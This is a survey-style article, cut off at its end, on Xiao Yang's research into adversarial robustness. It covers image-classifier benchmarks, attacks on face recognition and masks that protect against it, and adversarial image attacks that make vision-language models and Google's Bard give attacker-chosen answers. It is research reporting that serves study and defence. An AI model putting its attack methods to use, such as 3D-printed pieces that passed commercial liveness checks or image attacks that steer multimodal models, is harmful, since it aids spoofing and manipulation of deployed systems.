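# Xiao Yang's work on adversarial robustness and the safety alignment of AI models

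## Xiao Yang's background and the measurement of image-classifier robustness, 2019 to 2024

Xiao Yang (杨啸) is a computer scientist who studies adversarial robustness, which is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately tampers with its input. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing in June 2023, in the TSAIL group under Jun Zhu. Zhu, Hang Su and Yinpeng Dong are co-authors on most of his papers. His early papers study programs that recognise objects and faces in pictures. From 2023 on, his papers also cover vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and safety alignment, which means training a model to decline harmful requests.

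Yang interned at Tencent AI Lab with Zhifeng Li and Wenhan Luo from June 2018 to April 2019, before most of this work. At the security contest GeekPwn, his teams won an adversarial-patch event and an attack-and-defence event in October 2019, won a deepfake event a year later, and in 2021 used a pair of adversarial glasses to complete every challenge set on commercial face recognition services. In June 2021 he, Yichi Zhang and Shilong Liu finished second of 1,599 in a contest on attacking ImageNet classifiers. Tsinghua gave his thesis its outstanding doctoral dissertation award.

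### How an adversarial example works

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the correct label. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture so that the loss rises. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, state the attacker's problem for a picture x with true label y as follows:

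maximize J(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here J is the loss, x′ the altered picture and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The p determines how to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits how far each colour value of a pixel can move. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each value move by up to eight of its 255 steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the overall length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it over many. An altered picture that makes the model answer wrongly is an adversarial example.

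Small changes to many inputs can add up to a wrong classification, as a linear classifier shows. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs scaled between 0 and 1, and weights that all equal 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, each by 8/255, or about 0.031. Each change shifts the score by about 0.00031 in the same direction, for a total of about 0.31. That is enough to misclassify a picture whose score was on the correct side of the boundary by 0.2. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.01, because most of the individual shifts cancel out. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and a typical ImageNet picture has around 150,000.

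An attacker can treat a deep network as if it were linear close to a given image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) and the closely related projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps and recompute the slope each time, which makes them much stronger attacks.

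All of these attacks need the slope, which requires access to the model's internals, so they are called white-box attacks. Black-box attacks work without that access. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attackers by what information they can obtain. Some build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Others query the target and use its output probabilities (a score-based attack) or only its chosen class (a decision-based attack). In each setting, the attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the permitted change to the image and the attacker's knowledge of the model.

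The defence that matters most in what follows is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, write it as one problem nested in another:

minimize over the weights w the average, over training pictures, of [ the maximum of J(x′, y; w) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

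The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on its results. The three-step attack that Liu and colleagues used roughly quadruples the computation per update.

### The 2020 benchmark and its curves

By 2019 researchers were publishing defences faster than anyone could check whether they worked. Defensive distillation, for example, looked effective until a stronger attack defeated it. Researchers usually tested a new defence against a few attacks at a single perturbation budget, and results were rarely comparable between papers. *RoBIC* (2021), a later benchmark that cites the Tsinghua one, attributes much of this problem to attack parameters, which determine an attack's strength but which papers seldom report.

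Dong and colleagues presented their answer at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020; Yang is third of the seven authors. They count 15 attacks but use 12 distinct methods, because FGSM, BIM and a momentum variant of BIM are each counted twice, as white-box and as transfer attacks. The attacks cover all four levels of knowledge, both goals and both norms. The team tested them on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and eight for ImageNet (1,000 classes). One model in each group has no defence. The rest use adversarial training, compression of the input, random noise, ensembles of several networks, or training with a mathematical guarantee. The team deliberately included some defences that had already been broken, to see how they behave under each kind of attack.

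The table, taken from their CIFAR-10 results, gives the percentage of pictures that five of the models classify correctly, first without an attack and then under untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD-AT is adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES is a variant that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. RSE adds random noise inside the network, and ADP is an ensemble of networks trained to make different errors. NES and NATTACK are score-based attacks.

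| Model | No attack | FGSM, white-box | BIM, white-box | BIM, transfer | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, no defence | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| RSE | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

ADP and PGD-AT look equally robust when tested only with FGSM, at 56.0% accuracy each. An attack that takes twenty small steps instead of one large step reduces ADP to 12.2% but PGD-AT only to 48.3%. RSE has the highest accuracy against NES, apparently because its random outputs spoil the attacker's estimate of the gradient, but it keeps only 23.5% against a white-box attacker who allows for the randomness. Accuracy under transfer attacks differs little between the models, and even the undefended network keeps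 70.3%. That figure depends on the substitute model used to make the adversarial examples. The team used TRADES as the substitute, except when attacking TRADES itself, for which they used PGD-AT.

Each column of such a table gives scores at one setting, and the authors' main methodological point is that one setting is too few. They plot two curves instead. The first shows accuracy against perturbation budget. For each picture, they search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, and the accuracy at any budget ε is the share of pictures that need more than ε. The second curve shows accuracy against attack strength, measured by the number of steps or queries. It distinguishes a model whose accuracy falls after ten steps from one whose accuracy falls after a hundred, even if both end at zero.

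Rankings do change along these curves. Against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES beats PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 and loses to it at 0.15. This is a weak example because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the budget either model trained against, and changes of that size are no longer subtle. A better example came three years later, when Liu and colleagues compared two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks, one trained against a budget of 16/255 and the other against 4/255. Tested at 4/255, the first keeps 41.0% accuracy and the second 46.7%; at 8/255 the order reverses. Papers use both of these test budgets, and a benchmark fixed at either one would not have shown the reversal.

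*Adversarial Robustness Curves* proposed the curves in August 2019, four months before the first version of the Tsinghua team's benchmark appeared. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, also argued that scores at single budgets miss properties needed for a reliable comparison. Dong and colleagues added scale by running many attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions. They found that adversarially trained models were the most robust of those tested, even under the ℓ2 norm when the models had been trained only against ℓ∞ changes. However, these models were less accurate on ordinary pictures and took a lot of computation to train.

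The team wrote its own software to run these tests. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) explain in the preprint *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that existing libraries, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, each implemented fewer than ten of the team's 15 attacks, mostly white-box ones, and did not plot robustness curves. They also wanted to avoid the faults of an earlier platform, DeepSec, which had tested defences with adversarial examples made against undefended models rather than against the defended models themselves.

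The new platform, called RealSafe in the conference paper, was soon renamed ARES, short for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. The first version of *ARES* ran on TensorFlow, also accepted PyTorch models, and included the benchmark's 15 attacks and 16 models. Its successor, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, runs on PyTorch and adds attacks on object detectors, code for adversarial training and a set of trained models. The group opened the repository in March 2020, and as of March 2025 the last code update was in October 2023.

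### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which takes a nearly opposite approach to the same problem. It runs four fixed attacks with no parameters for the tester to choose and reports only the model's accuracy under those attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with fixed perturbation budgets and more than 120 models. They report that AutoAttack almost always measured lower robustness than the original publications had claimed. They also invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular defences, since researchers can eventually adapt defences to any standard test.

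AutoAttack better measures how many images a model still classifies correctly at a given perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues ran each attack with the same parameters against every model and left the effect of those parameters to later work, so their curves can overstate robustness where the settings favoured the defence. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) give some idea of the size of this error in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. One CIFAR-10 model they tested at a budget of 8/255 had 56.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 52.2% under AutoAttack.

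The single number cannot show a crossing like that of the two ResNet-152s. Nor does it separately measure how a model behind a web interface would fare against attackers who can only send queries. Researchers also dispute whether the standard test is realistic. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack at 8/255 leaves such clear statistical traces that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, and it becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The first objection matters for someone who deploys a classifier together with a detector. It is less relevant to the leaderboard, which ranks classifiers alone, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool that too. The second seems more serious, because so much of the published evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where images measure 32 pixels a side.

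### What training settings do to the scores

Better attacks did not settle which defences were better, because the models being tested also differed in other ways. *Bag of Tricks* examines this problem. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, with Yang as second of five authors. Pang and colleagues started from other researchers' benchmarks, which had found that stopping plain adversarial training early gained about as much as nearly all the improvements proposed since. They reviewed the settings used in more than twenty published methods and found them inconsistent even where the network architecture was the same.

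One setting stood out. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, and earlier work had used three values of it without much comment. The team trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each:

| Weight decay | No attack | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

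Robust accuracy changes by about seven points under PGD and nearly six under AutoAttack, while ordinary accuracy barely changes, so a researcher who tuned the setting on clean pictures would miss its effect on robustness. Pang and colleagues found that the smaller values made the network learn faster at first but overfit sooner, and that the larger value left more room between the training pictures and the decision boundary. They then retrained TRADES, changing little more than this setting, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by up to about four points, and it passed the best models then on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

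Other settings mattered less. Weakening the attack during training, for example, raised ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5%, but lowered accuracy by about one point under PGD and about two points under AutoAttack. Since new defences often claimed gains of a few points, the paper leaves real doubt about how many of those gains came from the defences. The paper also warns that its recipe may not carry over to other datasets.

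### The ImageNet study

Liu and colleagues, with Yang as fourth of ten authors, extended the benchmark to 55 ImageNet models in a February 2023 preprint that the *International Journal of Computer Vision* later published. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image network built on the attention mechanism that language models use, and found that more weight decay lowered its robustness, from 55.4% with none to 53.7% at the highest value. This conflicts with *Bag of Tricks*, though perhaps less than it appears, since the values they tried, 0.01 to 0.1, are 20 to 200 times the best one on CIFAR-10. Other changes to training still helped. Data augmentation, softened labels and averaging of the weights raised the same network's robustness from 48.7% with a bare recipe to 55.6%, again a gain of about seven points with no new defence. Most of the gain came from Mixup, which blends pairs of training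 pictures and their labels.

This study combines the two traditions by running AutoAttack and plotting the result as a curve. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the largest Swin model kept 62.3% accuracy, against 49.6% for the strongest RobustBench model in the comparison. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a modern design, reached 60.1%, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 34.1%. The team ran these attacks on 1,000 pictures, which leaves a margin of error of about three points either way. That is small enough to show that both modern designs beat ResNet-50, but too large to rank Swin against ConvNeXt.

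One group had reported that Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, while another had found no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different budgets the two groups used. Their results suggest that modern design features, such as larger filters and dividing the image into patches, matter more for robustness than attention does.

They also measured how adversarial training affects natural robustness, which is accuracy on pictures that differ from the training set for ordinary reasons, such as an odd viewpoint or bad weather. For the mid-sized Swin model, adversarial training lowered average accuracy over ten test sets from 46.7% to 42.0%. Accuracy fell from 25.5% to 15.5% on objects photographed from random angles, and from 35.8% to 13.1% on a collection of unmodified but difficult photographs. Accuracy on sketches rose from 32.4% to 39.3%.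 The pattern fits the view that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which helps with drawings but does little for objects seen from unusual angles. One architecture, the plain Vision Transformer, improved on average, and the researchers conjecture that adversarial examples served as extra training data for it.

Pre-training a network on the larger ImageNet-21K collection before adversarial training saved time but left the final robustness almost unchanged, at 57.4% against 57.3%. Starting from the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave a robustness of only 42.8%, compared with 49.7% for the same architecture trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the image half had learned to work with text, and that adversarial training largely had to rebuild it for use without text.

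## Attacks on face recognition and masks that protect against it, 2019 to 2024

A face recognition system must handle people who were not in its training data, so it compares photographs instead of sorting them into fixed classes as an image classifier does. A neural network turns each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers. Training brings the vectors of one person close together and moves those of different people apart. To compare two photographs, the system computes the similarity of their vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Verification compares one pair of photographs, for example when someone unlocks a phone. Identification searches a gallery of known faces for the one most similar to a new photograph, called the probe.

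Suppose the threshold is 0.30, two photographs of Anna have a similarity of 0.70, and a photograph of Ben has a similarity of 0.05 to either of them. In a dodging attack, which helps someone avoid surveillance, Anna alters one of her photographs until its similarity to the other falls to 0.25. The system no longer recognises her, and it does not matter whom she now resembles. In an impersonation attack, which could open a door or approve a payment, Ben alters his photograph until its similarity to Anna's rises to 0.35, and the system takes him for her.

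Yang is first author of the four papers on attacks and masks discussed below. He had started by working on defense. His Tsinghua University page lists a 2019 paper, on which he is joint first author, about anti-spoofing, which means detecting when a camera is pointed at a photograph, screen or mask instead of a live face.

### The RobFR benchmark

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied the methods of the image-classification benchmark to face recognition. They tested 15 ordinarily trained models, nine models with defences, and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent. They used FGSM, BIM, the momentum variant of BIM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that succeeds. They plotted attack success against perturbation budget and reported the median smallest change needed to fool each model.

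The ordinarily trained models judged 98.2% to 99.7% of pairs correctly on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection, but a white-box BIM attack could stop them recognising a person with a median change of only 1.06 to 1.78 of a pixel's 255 colour steps. Adversarial training raised the median change needed to about 10 steps, by far the best result of any defence. However, it reduced accuracy on untouched photographs to about 91%, which few operators of a door or a payment system would accept.

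Yang and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture matters more for robustness than the loss function used in training. Their figures support this for dodging but not for impersonation, where the loss made more difference. For dodging, the median change under BIM ranged from 1.17 to 1.78 steps among models with the same loss but different architectures, and from 1.41 to 1.78 among five models with the same architecture but different losses. For impersonation, it ranged from 0.77 to 1.09 steps across architectures and from 0.92 to 1.41 across losses.

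When the attacker had full access to the model, impersonation was easier than dodging for 14 of the 15 models, although the paper calls it the harder attack. On ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, impersonation took a median of 1.20 steps and dodging took 1.53. This may be because two strangers usually have a similarity near zero, so in the invented example above, Ben starts closer to the threshold than Anna does.

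Impersonation is harder when the attacker has to rely on transferability. Recognisers differ in which parts of the face they depend on, so a change tuned to one often fails on another. To reduce this problem, the team randomly hid small patches around the eyes, nose and other landmarks while computing the attack, so that it would not depend on any one region. The resulting pictures fooled the Microsoft service in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service was more resistant, but the team considered it still too vulnerable for uses where security is critical.

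### TIP-IM, a mask for published photographs

The same weakness can protect people. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, describes the targeted identity-protection iterative method (TIP-IM). It adds a faint pattern, the mask, to a photograph before its owner posts it on social media. Anyone can view the masked photograph without a key, despite the word "encryption" in the title. The adversary is a third party who collects such photographs and runs face searches on them without permission. The owner doesn't know which recogniser the adversary uses or which faces are in the gallery being searched.

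A photograph that simply dodged recognition would match whichever stranger happened to be nearest, and that stranger might suffer for it. TIP-IM therefore steers the photograph towards a set of target identities, who could be people who have agreed to this or computer-generated faces that belong to nobody. For the experiments, the team picked ten people from a public collection. The method solves this problem for a batch of photographs:

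minimize the average of [ D(xᵖ, xᵗ) − D(xᵖ, xʳ) ] + γ · MMD(Xᵖ, Xʳ), with ‖xᵖ − xʳ‖ ≤ ε for each photograph

Here xʳ is the original photograph, xᵖ the protected one and xᵗ a photograph of a target. D is the squared distance between two photographs' vectors, as computed by a recogniser the team had full access to. Without a mask, the photograph is at distance 0 from the original and, say, 1.9 from the target, so the bracket equals 1.9. If the mask reduces the distance to the target to 0.8 and increases the distance from the original to 1.2, the bracket falls to −0.4, and a search is likely to rank the target above the owner. This relies on other photographs of the two people having similar vectors, because the mask is made without access to the adversary's gallery.

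TIP-IM builds the mask in 50 small steps. At each step it tries a move towards every target and keeps the move that brings the photograph closest to a target relative to its distance from the original, so the preferred target can change between steps. This selection accounts for much of TIP-IM's advantage over other methods. When the team made masks on ArcFace and tested them on another recogniser, MobileFace, a target came first in 69.8% of searches. Aiming at the average of the ten targets gave 36.8%, and a strong existing attack aimed at a single target gave 16.8%.

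The remaining term, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), keeps the photograph looking natural. The perturbation budget ε allows each colour value to move by up to 12 steps, which can leave visible blotches on a face. MMD maps the protected photographs and the real ones into a feature space and measures the distance between the two groups' averages. Raising the term's weight, γ, from 0 to 3 increased the structural similarity between original and protected faces from 0.65 to 0.78, where 1 means identical, but weakened the protection somewhat. Even 0.78 seems well short of the paper's aim of photographs that look identical to people.

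For the main test, the team protected one photograph of each of 500 people and used it to search a gallery of about 10,000 pictures, which included unprotected photographs of the same people. The table gives the results, in percent, for masks made using ArcFace.

| Recogniser | A target comes first | The owner does not come first | The owner is not in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (known to the method) | 97.2 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
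| MobileFace | 69.8 | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| ResNet50 | 56.0 | 70.4 | 56.8 |
| FaceNet | 32.8 | 73.4 | 63.4 |
| SphereFace | 13.2 | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| CosFace | 11.4 | 84.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's headline protection rate of more than 95% applies only to the recogniser the team used to make the mask. On the five others, the owner stayed out of first place in 78% of searches on average and out of the top five in 68%. An investigator who checked the top five candidates would therefore find the right person about a third of the time. Some of the misses may be the recognisers' own errors, and the team did not tabulate how often each model fails on unprotected photographs. The figures for the targets matter less to the owner, and they depend on the adversary's gallery containing the targets, as it did here.

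In the commercial test, the team gave Tencent's face search only 20 photographs. Before protection, the search ranked the right person first for all 20. After protection, it ranked a target first for six and in the top five for 16. The right person's similarity scores fell to varying degrees, but the paper does not report how often that person dropped out of the results.

A later paper on the same task, *Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023), criticises TIP-IM for weak transfer, citing the 70.4% on ResNet50, and objects that the true identity mostly stays in the top five. The first point is fair, but the second overstates the results in the table, where even on ResNet50, the worst case, the owner remained in the top five in only 43% of searches.

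### Whether a published mask can last

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) raise the more basic objection that nobody can change a photograph once someone else has copied it, while recognisers keep improving. A mask therefore has to fool every future recogniser, each of which only has to cope with the masks already in circulation.

They tested two versions of Fawkes, a tool with 500,000 downloads, and a similar tool called LowKey. In their experiments one person masks every photograph they post, a company builds its recogniser from those photographs, and someone later submits an ordinary picture of the person, perhaps from a security camera. Against an older recogniser the tools worked, with error rates of 55% to 77% for people who used them and 8% for everyone else. The protection failed in two ways:

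- **Training on the tool's output.** Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey on a public set of faces. A recogniser trained on such masked pictures made no more errors on people who used the tools than on anyone else.
- **Waiting.** The April 2021 version of Fawkes already failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but largely failed against a recogniser built on CLIP, which had come out in the same month as LowKey.

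Updating the tool did not help people who had already posted photographs. The newer Fawkes fooled one recogniser every time when used alone, but the recogniser's error rate was only 6% when half of a person's photographs carried the older mask and the other half the newer one. A single unmasked photograph online also weakened the protection considerably. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people's only hope is legislation to restrict face recognition.

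They cite TIP-IM as a tool of this kind but did not test it. Fawkes and LowKey corrupt the photographs from which a company learns a face, whereas TIP-IM assumes that the adversary already has good photographs of the person and disguises a new one that the adversary wants to identify. The argument about time still applies, since the adversary can keep the disguised photograph and search again next year with a better recogniser. Training on the tool's output should work too, because the TIP-IM code is public. The damage would be more limited, though, because an old TIP-IM mask that fails reveals only who is in that one picture, while an old Fawkes mask that fails lets the company recognise the person in any future picture. Owners of new photographs can also use a newer mask, which does protect those photographs for a while. TIP-IM is best seen as a way to delay identification, and the rates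 on unseen recognisers suggest that for many photographs it would not cause any delay.

### Glasses and printed faces

Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera has an advantage over someone who has published a photograph, because the operator must choose a recogniser first and the wearer can then adapt to it. But a worn pattern covers only part of the face and reaches the recogniser through a camera, whereas a digital mask changes every pixel by an exact amount. Turning the head distorts the pattern, lighting alters its colours, a printer may not reproduce them accurately, and a flat print bends over the nose. Wearable patterns also need strong changes that people can easily see, so they are mainly a threat where nobody is watching, such as at a vending machine or a locked phone.

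The GeekPwn glasses of 2021 showed that such a pattern can nevertheless fool commercial services. Yang's Tsinghua University page does not record how many people wore the glasses or how many attempts they needed, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how reliably the glasses work.

*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) aims to measure how reliably adversarial patches fool face recognition. Earlier studies tested patches on a few volunteers in whatever room and light were available, which made their results hard to compare. The team built a simulator that reconstructs a three-dimensional face from one photograph, adds the patch, and renders the face in different poses and lighting. The test set covers 200 people and 37,600 images, with head rotations of up to 15 degrees in each direction.

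In the simulator, an earlier method that accounts only for two-dimensional changes such as rotation and shifting fooled ArcFace in 99.6% of impersonation attempts when the head turned sideways. Its success rate fell to 86.6% when the head tilted up or down, and to 73.7% when pose and lighting varied together. The team's method, Face3DAdv, designs the pattern to work across the simulated conditions, concentrating on the difficult ones, and reached 84.1% in the combined test. Both methods had full access to ArcFace in these tests. Against CosFace, which neither method had used, the earlier method succeeded in 6.8% of the combined tests and Face3DAdv in 19.7%.

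Five volunteers then wore printed glasses in front of a real camera. Against CosFace, Face3DAdv succeeded in 65% to 72% of attempts, depending on whether pose or lighting varied, compared with 42% to 58% for the strongest earlier method. On a commercial liveness check, 86% of Face3DAdv attempts passed, compared with 5% for the earlier method. Yang and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that the simulator approximates reality. With five people and two methods, it is better evidence for the simulator's ranking of the methods than for its exact percentages. A later version of the work appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2024.

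Liveness checks are the main obstacle for flat patterns, because depth and infrared cameras easily distinguish a flat print from skin. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore used 3D-printed pieces that follow the shape of a face around the eyes and nose. They searched for shapes and colours within a statistical model that describes a human face with a few hundred numbers, instead of adjusting thousands of surface points separately. The results looked smoother and usually transferred better to other recognition models. In a digital test on one commercial service, with ArcFace as the substitute model, this method succeeded in 87.0% of impersonation attempts, compared with 75.0% for adjusting the surface points directly and 36.3% for the better of two flat patterns.

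For the physical test, the team used 50 pairs of attacker and victim, where the earlier studies in their comparison had run between 3 and 30 tests. They report these results:

| Commercial system | Result |
|---|---|
| Three recognition services (Amazon, Face++, Tencent) | Mean similarity to the victim of 74.9% to 84.2%; no higher than about 24% without the printed piece |
| Four anti-spoofing services | 46, 48, 41 and 48 of 50 passed |
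| Four devices (two phones, two access control systems) | 23 of 50, 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 succeeded |

The tests on devices are the most realistic, since an attacker has to pass the identity check and the liveness check together, often against several sensors. Of 80 attempts, 39 succeeded, which is alarming for a lock. Ten attempts per device give only a rough estimate of each device's success rate. Six successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The figures for the recognition services are harder to interpret, because an average similarity does not show how many of the 50 pairs crossed the threshold. Yang and colleagues did not name the makers of the devices or say which result belongs to which service.

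### A defence that changes its viewpoint

The defences in RobFR each use a single image. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, ICLR 2024) lets the system move its camera to capture more views. It is designed to counter adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one part of a scene, in face recognition and object detection. Yang is the second of six authors and one of two corresponding authors.

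The system has two networks. The perception network combines the current view with a running summary of the earlier ones, then updates the summary and its prediction. The policy network uses the summary to select the camera's next position. After a few rounds, the prediction is based on several views, and a patch that misleads the recogniser from the front may be less effective from the side, where more of the real face or object is visible.

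A good move is one that removes the most uncertainty about the answer. Writing y for the answer, b for the summary so far and o for the new view, the policy should maximise

H(y | b) − H(y | b, o)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the system considers two identities equally likely, H is 1 bit. If the next view makes one of them 90% likely, H falls to 0.47 bits, so the view was worth 0.53 bits. Wu and colleagues prove that, for one standard training objective, the best policy chooses moves in this way. The proof assumes unlimited data and model capacity, and picking the best next view each time does not always give the best sequence of views. It also offers no guarantee against a patch that makes the system confident in a wrong answer from the start.

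The system was hard to train because the developer cannot compute how a small change in the policy would affect what a real camera sees. The team therefore used a simplified environment in which this calculation is possible. They also trained on a broad range of substitute patches instead of patches from any particular attack, so that the system would not learn to recognise one attacker's style. On attacks not used in training, the defence lowered the average attack success rate by 95%, and accuracy on unaltered scenes stayed the same or improved. Adversarial training in RobFR had reduced accuracy by about eight points, though it had to withstand a different kind of attack.

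The method needs a camera that can move, so it suits robots and steerable security cameras. With a phone or a fixed gate, the person would have to turn instead. An attacker who expects several views can prepare for them, and Face3DAdv already produces patterns that keep working as the head turns, though only within 15 degrees.

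## Attacks on vision-language models and benchmarks of their trustworthiness, 2023 to 2025

Most vision-language models join an image network to a language model. The image network, called the encoder, divides a picture into patches and turns them into vectors. A small connecting network, the projector, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors instead of the pixels, processes them together with the user's question, and writes its answer.

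The whole system therefore inherits the encoder's weaknesses. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the encoder produces almost the same vectors as it would for a ship, the language model will describe a ship, however well it reasons. Pictures are also easier to attack than questions, because an attacker can change pixels in tiny steps guided by the gradient of the loss, but can only swap one word for another. Many developers start from a public encoder such as CLIP, so attackers often have a good substitute for the encoder they need to fool. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacks computed on the encoder alone still work against several complete models, and need much less memory and time than attacks computed on the whole system.

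### Matching image features, then querying the model

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make six open models give answers chosen by the attacker. Yang is fourth of the seven authors, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The team treated the models as black boxes, did not change the user's question and kept to a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each picture, they chose a target sentence at random from a collection of captions. In one example, BLIP-2 describes an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

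The first stage relies on attacks transferring from public encoders. Here f is the surrogate's image encoder, g is its text encoder, x′ is the altered picture and c is the target sentence. The obvious method is to maximise f(x′)·g(c), the similarity between the altered picture and the sentence. The alternative is to have an image generator draw the sentence as a picture h(c), and then maximise f(x′)·f(h(c)), the similarity between the two pictures.

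On the surrogates themselves, the obvious method looked much better. With one version of CLIP it raised the similarity between picture and sentence from 0.14 to 0.57, against 0.30 for the alternative. But the generated pictures, which really do show what the sentence describes, scored only 0.31, so a score of 0.57 suggests that the attack was exploiting quirks of that particular encoder. On the six target models the alternative did better, and Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting. (Their scores for the obvious method are identical for BLIP and BLIP-2 under all five text encoders, which looks like a copying error, but the order is the same for the other four models.)

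The second stage queries the target model. Let s(x′) be the similarity between the model's answer and the target sentence. The attacker cannot compute its slope directly, so the attack adds small random changes δₙ to the picture, collects the model's answers and estimates

slope ≈ (1/Nσ) · Σ [ s(x′ + σδₙ) − s(x′) ] · δₙ

where σ is the size of the random changes and N, their number, is 100. A change that moves the answer towards the target sentence counts in its own direction, and one that moves it away counts in the opposite direction.

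The table gives the average similarity between the models' answers and the target sentences.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Image features matched | Features matched, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

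The table does not show how often a model gave the answer the attacker wanted, because its scores are not attack success rates and even unaltered pictures score around 0.4. The paper nevertheless describes the transfer attack alone as highly successful. That may be fair for BLIP and UniDiffuser, but the scores for LLaVA and Img2Prompt hardly changed until the team added queries.

The combination probably works best because each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. Feature matching depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target model. Queries measure the target model directly, but a hundred random changes give only a rough estimate of the gradient for an image with 150,000 or more values, and if the starting image is unrelated to the target sentence, few of those changes will bring the answer closer to it. The team tested whether the gain came simply from altering the image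 more by fixing the total budget at 8/255 and dividing it between the stages in different ways. A mixture beat either stage alone, though they ran this test only on UniDiffuser.

### The Bard study

A few months later the Tsinghua group turned to commercial chatbots. In September 2023 they tested Google's Bard for *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), on which Yang is fifth of nine authors. They altered 100 pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and asked Bard to describe them. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, and ignored mistakes about colour, number or background.

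The team compared two attacks. The image-embedding attack pushes the encoders' output as far as possible from the output for the original picture:

maximize Σ ‖fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)‖² over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over three surrogate encoders: a plain Vision Transformer, CLIP and the encoder of BLIP-2. The text-description attack uses three complete models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and makes a chosen wrong sentence more probable. It targets a specific sentence because a picture has many correct descriptions, and making one less probable may only lead the model to another.

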